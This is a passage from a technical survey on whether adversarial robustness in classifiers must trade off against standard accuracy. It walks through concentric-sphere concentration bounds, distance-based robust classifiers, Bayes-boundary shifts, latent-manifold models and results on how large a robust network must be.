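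The objection is correct about the distribution, but measured gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from the Tsipras distribution would show such gaps too. In the earlier example with 901 features, no sample of realistic size would contain two inputs with different labels whose perturbation balls meet. The classes would look well separated, yet no classifier with 99% standard accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on new inputs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, unlike these independent features, so the comparison does not prove that image data force the same trade-off. But the measured gaps alone cannot rule it out, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a dataset does not guarantee separation in the underlying distribution.

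The theorem still establishes that a conflict can persist with unlimited data and that the Bayes classifier can have almost no robustness even when its own error is close to zero. It does not establish this for photographs, where the answer depends on whether the features that survive a perturbation of size ε are enough to label nearly every image correctly. Tsipras and colleagues became more cautious about the claim. In the abstract for ICLR 2019, they wrote that an inherent tension "exists", but in the version they revised that September, they wrote that it "may exist".

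### Two concentric spheres

A second argument applies even when the classes neither overlap nor lie close together, provided the dimension is high and the classifier makes a few errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) spread the inputs of each class evenly over one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A classifier that puts its boundary at a distance of 1.15 from the centre makes no errors and withstands every Euclidean perturbation smaller than 0.15.

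Suppose another classifier mislabels a small share μ of the inner sphere. The average distance from a point to the nearest error depends on where the errors lie. An isoperimetric theorem, which relates the size of a set to how fast it grows at its edges, shows that for a given μ this distance is largest when the errors form a single round cap. The average distance to such a cap is therefore an upper bound for any arrangement of errors with the same μ.

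Let the cap consist of all points whose first coordinate exceeds t. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/n. For large n, the first coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. With Φ for the normal distribution function, the cap holds a share μ of the sphere if

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

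Nearly all points have a first coordinate close to 0, so a typical point has to move a distance of about t to reach the cap. Any other arrangement of the errors would be closer on average. For every classifier with error rate μ on the sphere, therefore,

typical distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

With μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are typically 1.41 apart. In 500 dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, and even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends nearly that far.

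Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors by following the gradient, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 away. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A test on 10 million inner-sphere points found no errors, which suggests an error rate of at most about three in ten million. For a rate that low, the formula allows a distance of at least 0.22, so the network was somewhat less robust than its accuracy permitted.

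They also trained 60 networks, using three designs and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The smallest design had one hidden layer, and the largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. For all three designs, whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate.

### Why the sphere bound ties robustness to accuracy

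On the spheres, fewer errors allow more robustness, whereas in the Tsipras distribution higher accuracy rules it out. The two results also use different definitions of adversarial error. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that bounds like the one for the spheres compare a prediction with the true label of the perturbed input, while Tsipras and colleagues compare it with the label of the original input. In the Tsipras distribution, an attack of size 2η usually changes which label is most probable. A classifier that follows the weak features then predicts the most probable label for the perturbed input, but it is counted as wrong because that differs from the original label.

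On the spheres, robustness requires very high accuracy. In 500 dimensions, doubling the typical distance to the nearest error, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. But this bound doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. They used a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training points, the ellipsoid lay entirely between the spheres. With one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, so errors existed in directions that random points almost never take.

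The data did not force those errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect ellipsoid, the average loss fell, the worst loss rose, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that needs only a modest amount of data to classify nearly all inputs correctly, even under attack. The method links two points if the distance between them is at most slightly more than √2. Two points on the inner sphere are usually about √2 apart, while a pair that includes a point on the outer sphere is usually at least 1.6 apart, so the links distinguish the inner sphere from the outer one.

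The bound also covers only errors on the sphere itself. A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.001 would make no such errors, but an adversary could cross that boundary by moving an inner point outwards by just over 0.001.

### What happens when the intrinsic dimension is low

The square root of n in the formula refers to the space that the sphere spans, and the sphere itself has intrinsic dimension n − 1. If a small sphere lies inside a much larger input space, the extra dimensions do not affect the bound for errors on the sphere. For images, the intrinsic dimension of about 20 that Salvatore and colleagues estimated is thus a better guide than the 3,072 pixel values. The formula gives these upper limits on the typical distance:

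| Dimension n | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% | One error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

At n = 25 and an error rate of 1%, the new bound allows a typical point to be as far as 0.47 from the nearest error on its own sphere. The other class is only 0.3 away, which already limits full robustness to 0.15, so the bound adds no further restriction. It would force the typical distance below 0.15 only for a classifier that mislabels more than about 23% of the sphere.

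The formula is less reliable in this range because it treats a coordinate as normally distributed and a curved path as straight. For a 1% cap at n = 25, the errors from these approximations nearly cancel, and an exact calculation also gives 0.47. At an error rate of one in a million, the formula gives 0.95, but the exact value is 0.87. The formula fails completely for still rarer errors. At a rate of 10⁻²⁰ it gives 1.85, although no point on the equator is more than 1.41 from the centre of the cap.

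Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a version with explicit constants, which avoids the normal approximation. Take any set that covers at least half the sphere and add every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. The enlarged set covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. For ε = 0.1 and n = 500, this is 95%. For n = 25 it is 44%, less than the half that the set covered to begin with, so the bound is empty. To guarantee 95% at n = 25, ε has to be about 0.46.

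The results also depended strongly on dimension. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10. Their attack found no errors in any fully trained network below 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some. At 100 dimensions, it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7.

### Concentration beyond spheres

A distribution is concentrated if almost all of its probability lies close to any set that holds a noticeable share of it. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to all such distributions. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest probability that a set with probability at least α can have after it is expanded by ε in every direction. If a classifier has an error rate of α on unperturbed inputs, its error rate under attack is at least h(α, ε), because the adversary can move every input in the expanded set to one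 that the classifier already gets wrong.

For normally distributed classes on a line, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that a small attack of size ε increases the error by at least about ε times the sum of the data densities at the classifier's boundary points. A classifier with more boundary points is therefore less robust if data lie at those points. Entanglement can reduce robustness in this way, but only where the gaps between the classes are too narrow to keep the boundary clear of data.

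Shafahi and colleagues go further and include classifiers that make no errors on unperturbed inputs. Suppose that the density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform distribution over all possible images, and that the classifier assigns the class at most half of that space. In the form in which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the result, a share of at least

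1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

of the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an input that the classifier labels differently. At ε = 1.7, roughly the size of a full 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-10, the fraction multiplying U is about 1 in 90,000. If U were 1, almost every image would be vulnerable. But natural images occupy a tiny part of the space. Restricting each of the 3,072 values to 99% of its range already raises U to at least 26 trillion, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues themselves regard the distribution of the data, and not the dimension, as the main cause of vulnerability.

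Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how much of the error under attack concentration could explain in real datasets. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and takes in as few more as possible when expanded by ε. A classifier that made its errors exactly in that region would be as robust as its accuracy allowed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they found a region whose share grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. An adversarially trained network had a standard error of 12.7% and an error of 53.0% under attack, so concentration can account for little more than half of its error under attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the region grew to 8.3% and the network's error under attack was 10.7%, so the network was already near the limit.

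These measurements may understate the true limit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the search ignores labels, so it can place the errors wherever they spread least, including among images that no reasonable classifier would get wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues also note that a learning algorithm might be unable to find a classifier whose errors fall there.

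Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the sphere bound a warning about geometry and doubts that it alone explains adversarial examples in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension more directly by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. As resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the input space, contrary to what most concentration theorems assume. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to construct, both for standard networks and for those designed for robustness. The experiments do not show whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

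## The case that separated classes allow both

Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier always exists when the gap between the classes is wide enough, and their proof shows how to build it. None of the arguments for a forced trade-off rules out such a classifier in this case.

### A classifier built from distances

Take two classes. Let X⁺ be the set of all inputs that the positive class can produce, and X⁻ the same for the negative class. Statisticians call these sets the supports of the classes. Suppose the classes are r-separated, so that every point of X⁺ is at least 2r from every point of X⁻. Write dist(x, S) for the distance from x to the nearest point of a set S, measured in the adversary's norm. The classifier computes

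f(x) = ( dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺) ) / 2r

and answers "positive" if f(x) is above zero and "negative" if it is below. In other words, it chooses the class whose nearest possible input is closer.

The proof that this classifier is robust starts with a bound on how fast f can change. By the triangle inequality, moving an input by a distance t changes its distance to any set by at most t. The numerator of f then changes by at most 2t and f by at most t/r, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1/r.

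A positive input is at distance 0 from X⁺ and at least 2r from X⁻, so f is at least 1 there. Likewise, f is at most −1 at every negative input. An adversary with ε below r can change f by at most ε/r, which is less than 1, so the sign stays correct. Standard and robust accuracy are therefore both 100% for every ε below r. At ε = r, two perturbation balls may touch at a point where f is zero.

With more than two classes, the classifier assigns an input to the nearest class. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

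The classifier can also be confident. If it uses 4.6·f as its log-odds, its confidence is at least 0.99 at every unperturbed input, and the slope of the log-odds is at most 4.6/r. No classifier this confident on both sides of the gap can have a smaller maximum slope.

The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the classes. For the two concentric spheres, for example, its boundary lies exactly halfway between them.

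### Entangled classes with a constant gap

If the disc grows in proportion to the number of turns, the gap between the two spirals is about 0.1 with either five or twenty turns, and r is about 0.05. On the shortest path from one arm to the other, f falls steadily from 1 to −1, and its Lipschitz constant is about 20. In both cases, the distance classifier has 100% standard accuracy, and 100% robust accuracy for ε up to about 0.05.

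Adding turns while keeping the gap the same lengthens the boundary but does not make f steeper or lower standard or robust accuracy, so entanglement alone does not force a trade-off. If the extra turns must fit in the same disc, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its original width and the Lipschitz constant of f rises to 80.

If the log-odds are 4.6·f and the classes are 0.1 apart, an adversary with ε = 0.04 cannot change the label but can lower the confidence from 0.99 to about 0.71.

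### What the proof assumes

The distance classifier requires the full supports of both classes, but in practice only a sample is available. Replacing the supports with the training examples gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each input the label of the closest training example. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers differ on any finite sample.

The difference matters where the sample is sparse. Suppose the nearest training example of an input's own class is a distance s away, and the classes are 2r apart. An attack of size ε leaves that example at most s + ε away and every example of the other class at least 2r − ε away. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore guaranteed to be right if s is less than 2r − 2ε. On the spirals with a gap of 0.1 and ε = 0.04, the guarantee requires a training example on the same arm less than 0.02 from the original input.

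A single pair of close inputs with different labels violates the separation condition, but the argument still works if such inputs are rare. Suppose the classes become r-separated once we remove inputs with total probability δ. A distance classifier built from the remaining inputs then has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ for every ε below r. Yang and colleagues connect this result to adversarial pruning, a training method that removes examples until the rest are r-separated.

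The theorem also leaves open whether a neural network of ordinary size can represent such a function, the question raised by Nakkiran's argument about simple models. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. Without the test images, the same training method reached only 41.75% robust accuracy. An ordinary network can thus fit these images accurately and robustly, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would be robust on new ones.

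### Classes that overlap

Morris and colleagues work out how far the most robust classifier departs from the Bayes classifier when two classes overlap and their data have a density throughout the input space.

Let ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the overall probability of its class. Let A₀ be the region where ρ₁ is larger than ρ₀, which the Bayes classifier labels 1, and let A_ε be the corresponding region for a classifier with the lowest possible robust error at radius ε. The theorem bounds the Hausdorff distance between these regions:

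H(A, B) = the larger of

- the greatest distance from a point of A to the set B
- the greatest distance from a point of B to the set A

Suppose two discs are identical except that one has a needle of length 1 sticking out of it. If the needle is very thin, their areas are almost equal, but their Hausdorff distance is still 1. A small Hausdorff distance therefore rules out thin spikes and stray islands that a comparison of areas would miss.

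Within any bounded part of the space, Morris and colleagues prove that

H(A_ε, A₀) ≤ C₀·√ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz,

H(A_ε, A₀) ≤ C₁·ε if the Bayes boundary is smoother.

A Lipschitz boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes. For a Euclidean adversary, "smoother" means that the direction of the boundary changes at a limited rate, which excludes corners. For the maximum norm, a different condition allows some shapes with flat sides. The theorem also requires that, near the Bayes boundary, the difference between ρ₀ and ρ₁ grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

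*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) gave an earlier bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the ambient dimension. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.999, so the bound hardly improves as ε shrinks. In the new bounds, the exponent of ε does not depend on the dimension.

### Why the boundary stays close

The proof uses a formula that Morris and Murray take from earlier work: robust error equals standard error plus the probability that an input is labeled correctly but lies within ε of the classifier's boundary. For small ε, the second term is roughly ε times the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of data along it. The optimal robust classifier may therefore have a higher standard error than the most accurate classifier, because its boundary is shorter or runs through sparser data.

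To bound how far A_ε can extend outside A₀, suppose that it contains a point at distance D outside A₀, where label 0 is more probable. Changing the label to 0 in a ball of radius R around this point reduces the error by at least a constant times D per unit of volume throughout the ball, because the difference between the densities grows with the distance from the Bayes boundary. The change also creates a new boundary around the ball, which exposes nearby inputs with label 1 to attack and increases the error by at most a constant times ε/R per unit of volume. If the reduction were larger than the increase, the new classifier would have a lower robust error than A_ε, so A_ε would not be optimal. Hence D can be at most of order ε/R.

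The ball must stay outside A₀, so near a boundary with corners its radius R can only be proportional to D. Then D is at most of order ε/D, and therefore at most of order √ε. A smooth boundary leaves room for a ball of fixed radius R whose centre lies farther out and whose edge passes close to the point, so D is at most of order ε.

Two simplified examples suggest that these rates cannot be improved. In the first, A₀ has a right-angled corner. Rounding it off on a scale s shortens the boundary by about 0.43·s, which reduces the error due to the boundary's length by 0.43·ε·s but adds standard errors of order s³. These two effects balance when s is of order √ε. With the densities that Morris and colleagues use, the tip retreats by about 1.1·√ε, or 0.11 at ε = 0.01. In the second example, A₀ is a disc of radius 1, which shrinks by only about ε, or 0.01. Robustness thus changes corners much more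 than smooth stretches of boundary.

### From the position of the boundary to the error rate

The theorem bounds how far the boundary moves, but the number of errors this causes depends on how much data lies between the old and new boundaries. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) bounds the added error for data on a line. Suppose that the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust classifier each label M intervals positive, that matching endpoints are at most ε apart, and that neither class has a density above K. The robust classifier's standard error then exceeds the Bayes error by at most 4εMK.

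Even a smooth problem can have a real trade-off. Take two equally likely Gaussian classes centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The Bayes classifier chooses the narrower class between −1.36 and 1.36. At ε = 0.5, Frank's formula moves these endpoints out to ±2.35, about twice as far as ε. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
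|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 66.1% | 48.1% |
| Optimal robust classifier | 61.1% | 54.5% |

Robustness lowers standard accuracy by five percentage points here, although the boundary consists of only two points. This happens because the classes overlap and their densities fall off at different rates on the two sides of each boundary point.

The bound can become uninformative when ε is comparable to the width of the bends, as an example with interleaved strips shows. The strips have width w and touch one another in a long row along a line, with the classes alternating and the data spread evenly. If M strips are positive and M negative, each class has a density of 1/(2Mw) on its own strips, and the bound 4εMK becomes 2ε/w. The number of strips cancels, so the bound depends only on the ratio of ε to the strip width, and it reaches 100% at ε = w/2.

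An exact calculation shows that the change comes earlier, at ε = w/4. Inputs within ε of a boundary point on either side can be pushed across it, so the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 2ε/w if we ignore the two ends of the row. Up to ε = w/4, no classifier has a lower robust error, and there is no trade-off. Beyond that point, it is better to predict one class everywhere, which gives a robust error of 50%. Frank finds the same threshold for a single strip of width 1/2 surrounded by the other class, where the optimal robust classifier assigns the strip to the surrounding class once ε reaches 1/8.

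An erased strip need not lose all its standard accuracy. Frank points out that, while ε is below half the strip's width, the points more than ε from its edges can take either label without changing the robust error. For strips of width 1 and ε = 0.3, the options are:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 100% | 40% |
| Always gives the same label | 50% | 50% |
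| Same, but correct in the middle 0.4 of each erased strip | 70% | 50% |

Two classifiers with the best possible robust accuracy can therefore differ by 20 percentage points in standard accuracy. The Bayes error is zero in this example, so the trade-off comes only from how close the classes are to each other.

### Where the bounds on the boundary are empty

The strips have sharp edges, whereas Morris and colleagues assume continuous densities. Even so, their bounds also weaken when ε is large relative to a strip's width. Their proof needs a ball with a radius of at least 4dε inside a region where one label is more probable. In the plane, a strip must then be at least 16ε wide. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it must be about 24,600ε wide. At ε = 8/255 that width is 771, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the maximum norm. For larger ε, Morris and colleagues make the constant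 so large that the bound exceeds the size of the region under study, so it is true but gives no information.

The theorem also does not apply to data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, because such data have no density in the ambient space. Adding a little noise would give them a density, but it would change very steeply near the manifold, and the constants in the bounds depend on that steepness.

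Classes separated by an empty gap are also excluded, because the Bayes boundary can run anywhere in the gap and so is not unique. For classes with densities but no unique Bayes boundary, Morris and Murray prove that, as ε shrinks, the robust boundary ends up between the boundaries of the smallest and largest Bayes classifiers. When there is an empty gap, the robust boundary therefore ends up somewhere inside it. The distance classifier already covers this case for every ε up to half the gap's width. Neither theorem covers classes that touch or overlap on a thin manifold.

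Morris and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers fitted to a finite sample. It assumes that every input in the region can occur with both labels, the opposite of separated classes. For a Lipschitz boundary, the proof requires a sample with no gaps wider than about ε^(3/2), which takes roughly ε^(−3d/2) examples in d dimensions. At ε = 0.031, this is about 30,000 examples in two dimensions and 10⁴⁵ in twenty. A smooth boundary requires even more. Morris and colleagues expect that fewer examples would suffice, but their estimate of the number needed still grows exponentially with the dimension.

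### Data from a low-dimensional latent space

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study overlapping classes that do lie on a manifold. They first draw a hidden, or latent, point z with k coordinates and then turn it into an input x with d coordinates, where d is larger than k:

x = φ(Wz).

W is a d × k matrix, and φ is a function applied to each coordinate separately, with slope at least some constant c > 0. In the first model, the label y is +1 or −1, and z is Gaussian with mean yμ and standard deviation 1 in every direction. In the second, z is Gaussian with mean 0, and the probability that y = +1 rises with a weighted sum of z's coordinates. The classes overlap in both models.

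The result depends on σ_min(W), the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction of the latent space. For an adversary limited to ε in the p-norm, with p at least 2, the condition is

ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0 as d grows.

The Euclidean norm is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. If the condition holds, the gap between the Bayes classifier's standard and robust errors shrinks to zero, so its standard and robust accuracy are both nearly the best possible.

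The proof for the first model is short. The Bayes classifier works backwards from x to the latent point and compares it with a flat boundary. A Euclidean change of size ε moves the recovered point by at most ε/(c·σ_min(W)). Only inputs whose latent points lie within that distance of the boundary are vulnerable, and because the density of a standard normal variable never exceeds 1/√(2π),

robust error − standard error ≤ ε / (√(2π) · c · σ_min(W)).

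Suppose that φ leaves its input unchanged, each coordinate of x has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and W stretches all latent directions equally. Then σ_min(W) = √(d/k). With d = 3,072 and k = 20, σ_min(W) is about 12.4, and an adversary with a Euclidean radius of 1 adds at most 3.2 percentage points to the error. If k = d, the limit is 40 points.

Much of this improvement occurs because adding coordinates increases the distances between inputs while ε stays fixed, so the classes become farther apart relative to ε. Under the maximum norm, the advantage disappears because the adversary can change every added coordinate as well. In the same example, the ratio in the condition becomes ε·√k, which does not depend on d. At ε = 0.1 and k = 20, the bound is 18 percentage points for any number of pixels.

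The choice of classifier matters too. The data determine the Bayes classifier only on the manifold, so a version that gave arbitrary labels elsewhere would have the same standard accuracy and could be completely fragile. Javanmard and Mehrabi use the version that, when φ is the identity, ignores the off-manifold part of a change to the input. They also show that a classifier that looks only at the first coordinate of x keeps a fixed gap between its two errors, however large d becomes. When φ is the identity, they prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier closes the gap under the same condition without knowledge of the manifold, since the training method does not use W.

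Both models have a flat boundary in the latent space, so the theorems do not address entangled classes. Javanmard and Mehrabi allowed more complicated boundaries in an experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST. They fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the zeros and another to the sixes, with each Gaussian concentrated near a flat surface of dimension 1, 10 or 100. They generated new images from these mixtures and computed the Bayes classifier for them. For one generated six at each dimension, they increased the Euclidean size of the attack until the Bayes classifier failed. It failed at 22.6 for dimension 1, at 11 for dimension 10 and at 7 for dimension 100.

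The direction agrees with the theory, but the radii are probably too large. Javanmard and Mehrabi computed the attacks against a separate neural network and then applied them to the Bayes classifier. An attack aimed directly at the Bayes classifier might have succeeded with a smaller change.

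## The case that a robust boundary is too complex for ordinary models

When classes are separated, an accurate and robust classifier always exists, but small models may only be able to express accurate classifiers that are not robust. These models will then show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even where the data do not force one. Nakkiran (2019) proposed this explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, arguing that a robust image classifier probably exists because people seem to classify images robustly.

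### Accurate linear classifiers that cannot be robust

In Nakkiran's first example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of d features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple models are linear classifiers, which multiply the features by fixed weights and predict the sign of the sum.

With d = 10,000 and equal weights, the sum averages 200 in the direction of the correct label and has a standard deviation of about 100, so the standard accuracy is 97.7%. Random noise that shifts each feature by between −0.5 and 0.5 only lowers the accuracy to 97.3%. But an adversary with ε = 0.5 in the maximum norm can shift all the features in the same direction, which moves the sum by 5,000 and reverses almost every prediction.

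A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. Its standard and robust accuracies are both 97.7%, the highest possible. The features are about as weak as those in the Tsipras distribution, but here the adversary cannot hide their original values.

For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1, with γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)).

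The 0.02 is the average of y times a feature. Nakkiran's formula has 0.01, which is apparently an error but makes little difference at ε = 0.5.

To prove the inequality, suppose the classifier uses s features. It withstands the attack only if the correct features outnumber the wrong ones by more than εs, although the average lead is just 0.02s. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, limits the probability of such a lead to exp(−(ε − 0.02)²s/2). The standard error is at least 0.49^s, the probability that all s features are wrong at once. Combining the two bounds eliminates s.

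At ε = 0.5, γ is about 0.16, so a classifier with a standard error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 48%. Its actual robust accuracy is practically zero, because such a classifier needs about 13,500 features and 0.49^s greatly underestimates its standard error. For arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proves only that the robust error stays above some positive constant.

The example is hard for linear classifiers but easy for neural networks. Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and two such units per feature can do the rounding at ε = 0.5.

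Robust classification is harder in Nakkiran's second example. Let z be a random string of d bits, and let g be a function of z that no program can predict much better than chance without running for time exponential in d. The label is g(z), and the input consists of z and one extra feature equal to ε·g(z). A classifier that reads the extra feature makes no errors, but an adversary can erase that feature, and a robust classifier must then compute g(z) from the bits. For ε below 1/2 it can recover the bits by rounding, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, but it needs exponential time. This is true even though inputs with different labels are at least 1 apart in the maximum norm. Nakkiran thinks such functions are unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests a milder version in which g is hard only for networks of a certain size.

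### How large a robust network must be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, measure complexity by the number of parameters. They consider two r-separated classes in the unit cube that a single flat boundary can separate. The adversary's radius may be any fixed fraction of r, however small. They prove that, in the worst case, a ReLU network needs at least about

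(1/(2r))^((d−1)/6)

parameters to bring its robust error below a certain positive constant, provided that no part of the data is too rare.

The proof places points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates. Each coordinate takes K values, where K is 1/(2r) rounded down, so neighbouring points are at least 2r apart. Each of the K^(d−1) points receives an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other. A flat boundary at 1/2 in the last coordinate classifies every unperturbed point correctly. But an adversary can set the last coordinate of every point to exactly 1/2, so a robust network has to reproduce the arbitrary labels from the grid positions alone.

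Small networks cannot do this for every labelling. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, it grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of parameters. If M parameters were enough for each labelling, a single larger network with about M³ parameters could reproduce all of them by changing its weights. Its VC dimension would be at most about M⁶ but would have to be of order K^(d−1), so M must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6). With r = 0.05 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 10^512 parameters.

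These classes have the lowest possible entanglement, because one flat piece separates them. Yet for most labellings, a boundary that also leaves a margin around the data needs exponentially many pieces. Requiring robustness can therefore make a simple problem very complicated. The difficulty comes from labels that follow no pattern. If the labels alternated like the colours of a checkerboard, a small program could classify each point by rounding its coordinates and checking whether their sum was even. The theorem does not show whether photographs resemble the patternless case.

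Li and colleagues show that a network can robustly fit n training examples with far fewer parameters, about nd up to logarithmic factors. The network that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images only had to fit a finite set, so it is consistent with the exponential bound.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, work out how the number of parameters needed for robustness depends on ρ, the ratio of ε to half the smallest gap between classes. They prove that robustness requires essentially no extra parameters if ρ is small enough, but with 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the proof applies only when ρ is below about 1/14,000,000. For larger ρ, if the number of examples n exceeds the number of dimensions d, some datasets require at least ρ²d units in the first hidden layer.

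A small dataset shows where ρ²d comes from. One class is a single point at the origin, and the other is d points, each at distance 1 along a different axis. The adversary can move any input by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ/2. A first layer with m units can detect changes in at most m independent directions. For each axis, the part of the unit step that the layer can detect must have length at least ρ, or the adversary can make the point and the origin look identical to the layer. The squares of these d lengths add up to at most m, so m is at least ρ²d. With ρ = 0.3 and d = 3,072, the minimum is 277 units, or about 850,000 weights, which is fewer than many ordinary image networks have.

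### Data on a low-dimensional manifold

If the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, the exponent depends mainly on k. Writing c for ε/r, Li and colleagues prove that about

(√d / ((1 − c)r))^(k′)

parameters are enough, where k′ is of order k·log d. They start from a version of the distance classifier with a slope of at most 1/r, then approximate it on small patches of the manifold. The number of patches grows exponentially with k. The result covers only on-manifold perturbations, so the network may still fail when an adversary leaves the manifold.

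They also prove a lower bound of order (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2). They again fit as many points as possible on the manifold, at least 2r apart, and allow arbitrary labels. A condition on the manifold's curvature ensures that enough points fit.

For images, the two bounds are too far apart to be useful. With k = 20, d = 3,072, r = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the lower bound is less than one parameter. The upper bound is about 10^58 even if k′ is only as large as k.

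### When a network fits wrong labels

A network can also be fragile because it has enough capacity to fit mistakes in the training data. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves this under certain conditions. For example, suppose that 100 balls of radius b cover all the data, and that each holds 1% of the inputs, all from one class. Draw about 92,000 training examples and flip each label with a probability of 1%. There is then at least a 99% chance that every ball contains a mislabelled example. If so, a classifier of any size that fits all the training labels is wrong at each of these examples, and an adversary with ε = 2b can move any input to one of them. The robust accuracy is therefore zero, even if the standard accuracy is 100%.

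In an experiment on MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the training images, or about 9,000. Ordinary training fitted all of these labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted most of the random labels.

Adversarial training also fails to fit some unusual but correctly labeled training images, such as those of a rare kind of cat. Sanyal and colleagues argue that this lowers standard accuracy on similar test images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a Euclidean radius of 1 reduced their network's standard accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% on the training images and from 95.25% to 81.62% on the test images.

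### Representations that allow robustness

Sanyal and colleagues' second explanation concerns representation, meaning the features a classifier uses to describe its input. In a simplified version of their example, one class lies at the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other at (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A straight line can separate the classes, but its distance from the nearest point is at most 0.35. A staircase that gives every point its own square cell is 0.5 away from each point. Sanyal and colleagues use small balls instead of points and prove that every straight boundary that fits the data is less robust than the staircase, although they only guarantee that its robust error is at least 0.05%.

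A classifier can produce the staircase by rounding both coordinates and checking whether their sum is even. The family of such classifiers has a slightly lower VC dimension than the family of straight lines, although the staircase looks more complex than the line. With a suitable representation, a very simple rule can therefore produce a boundary with many pieces.

In another of their examples, a more restricted family of classifiers is more robust. Inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the true label depends on whether a hidden subset of the number's binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Some training labels are wrong. A family limited to rules of this kind cannot fit the wrong labels, and with enough data, its best-fitting member makes no errors on new inputs, even under attack with ε below 1/4. A second family, which can assign labels to any collection of intervals,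 can fit every wrong label and keep 100% standard accuracy, but its robust error is then at least 10% at every positive radius.

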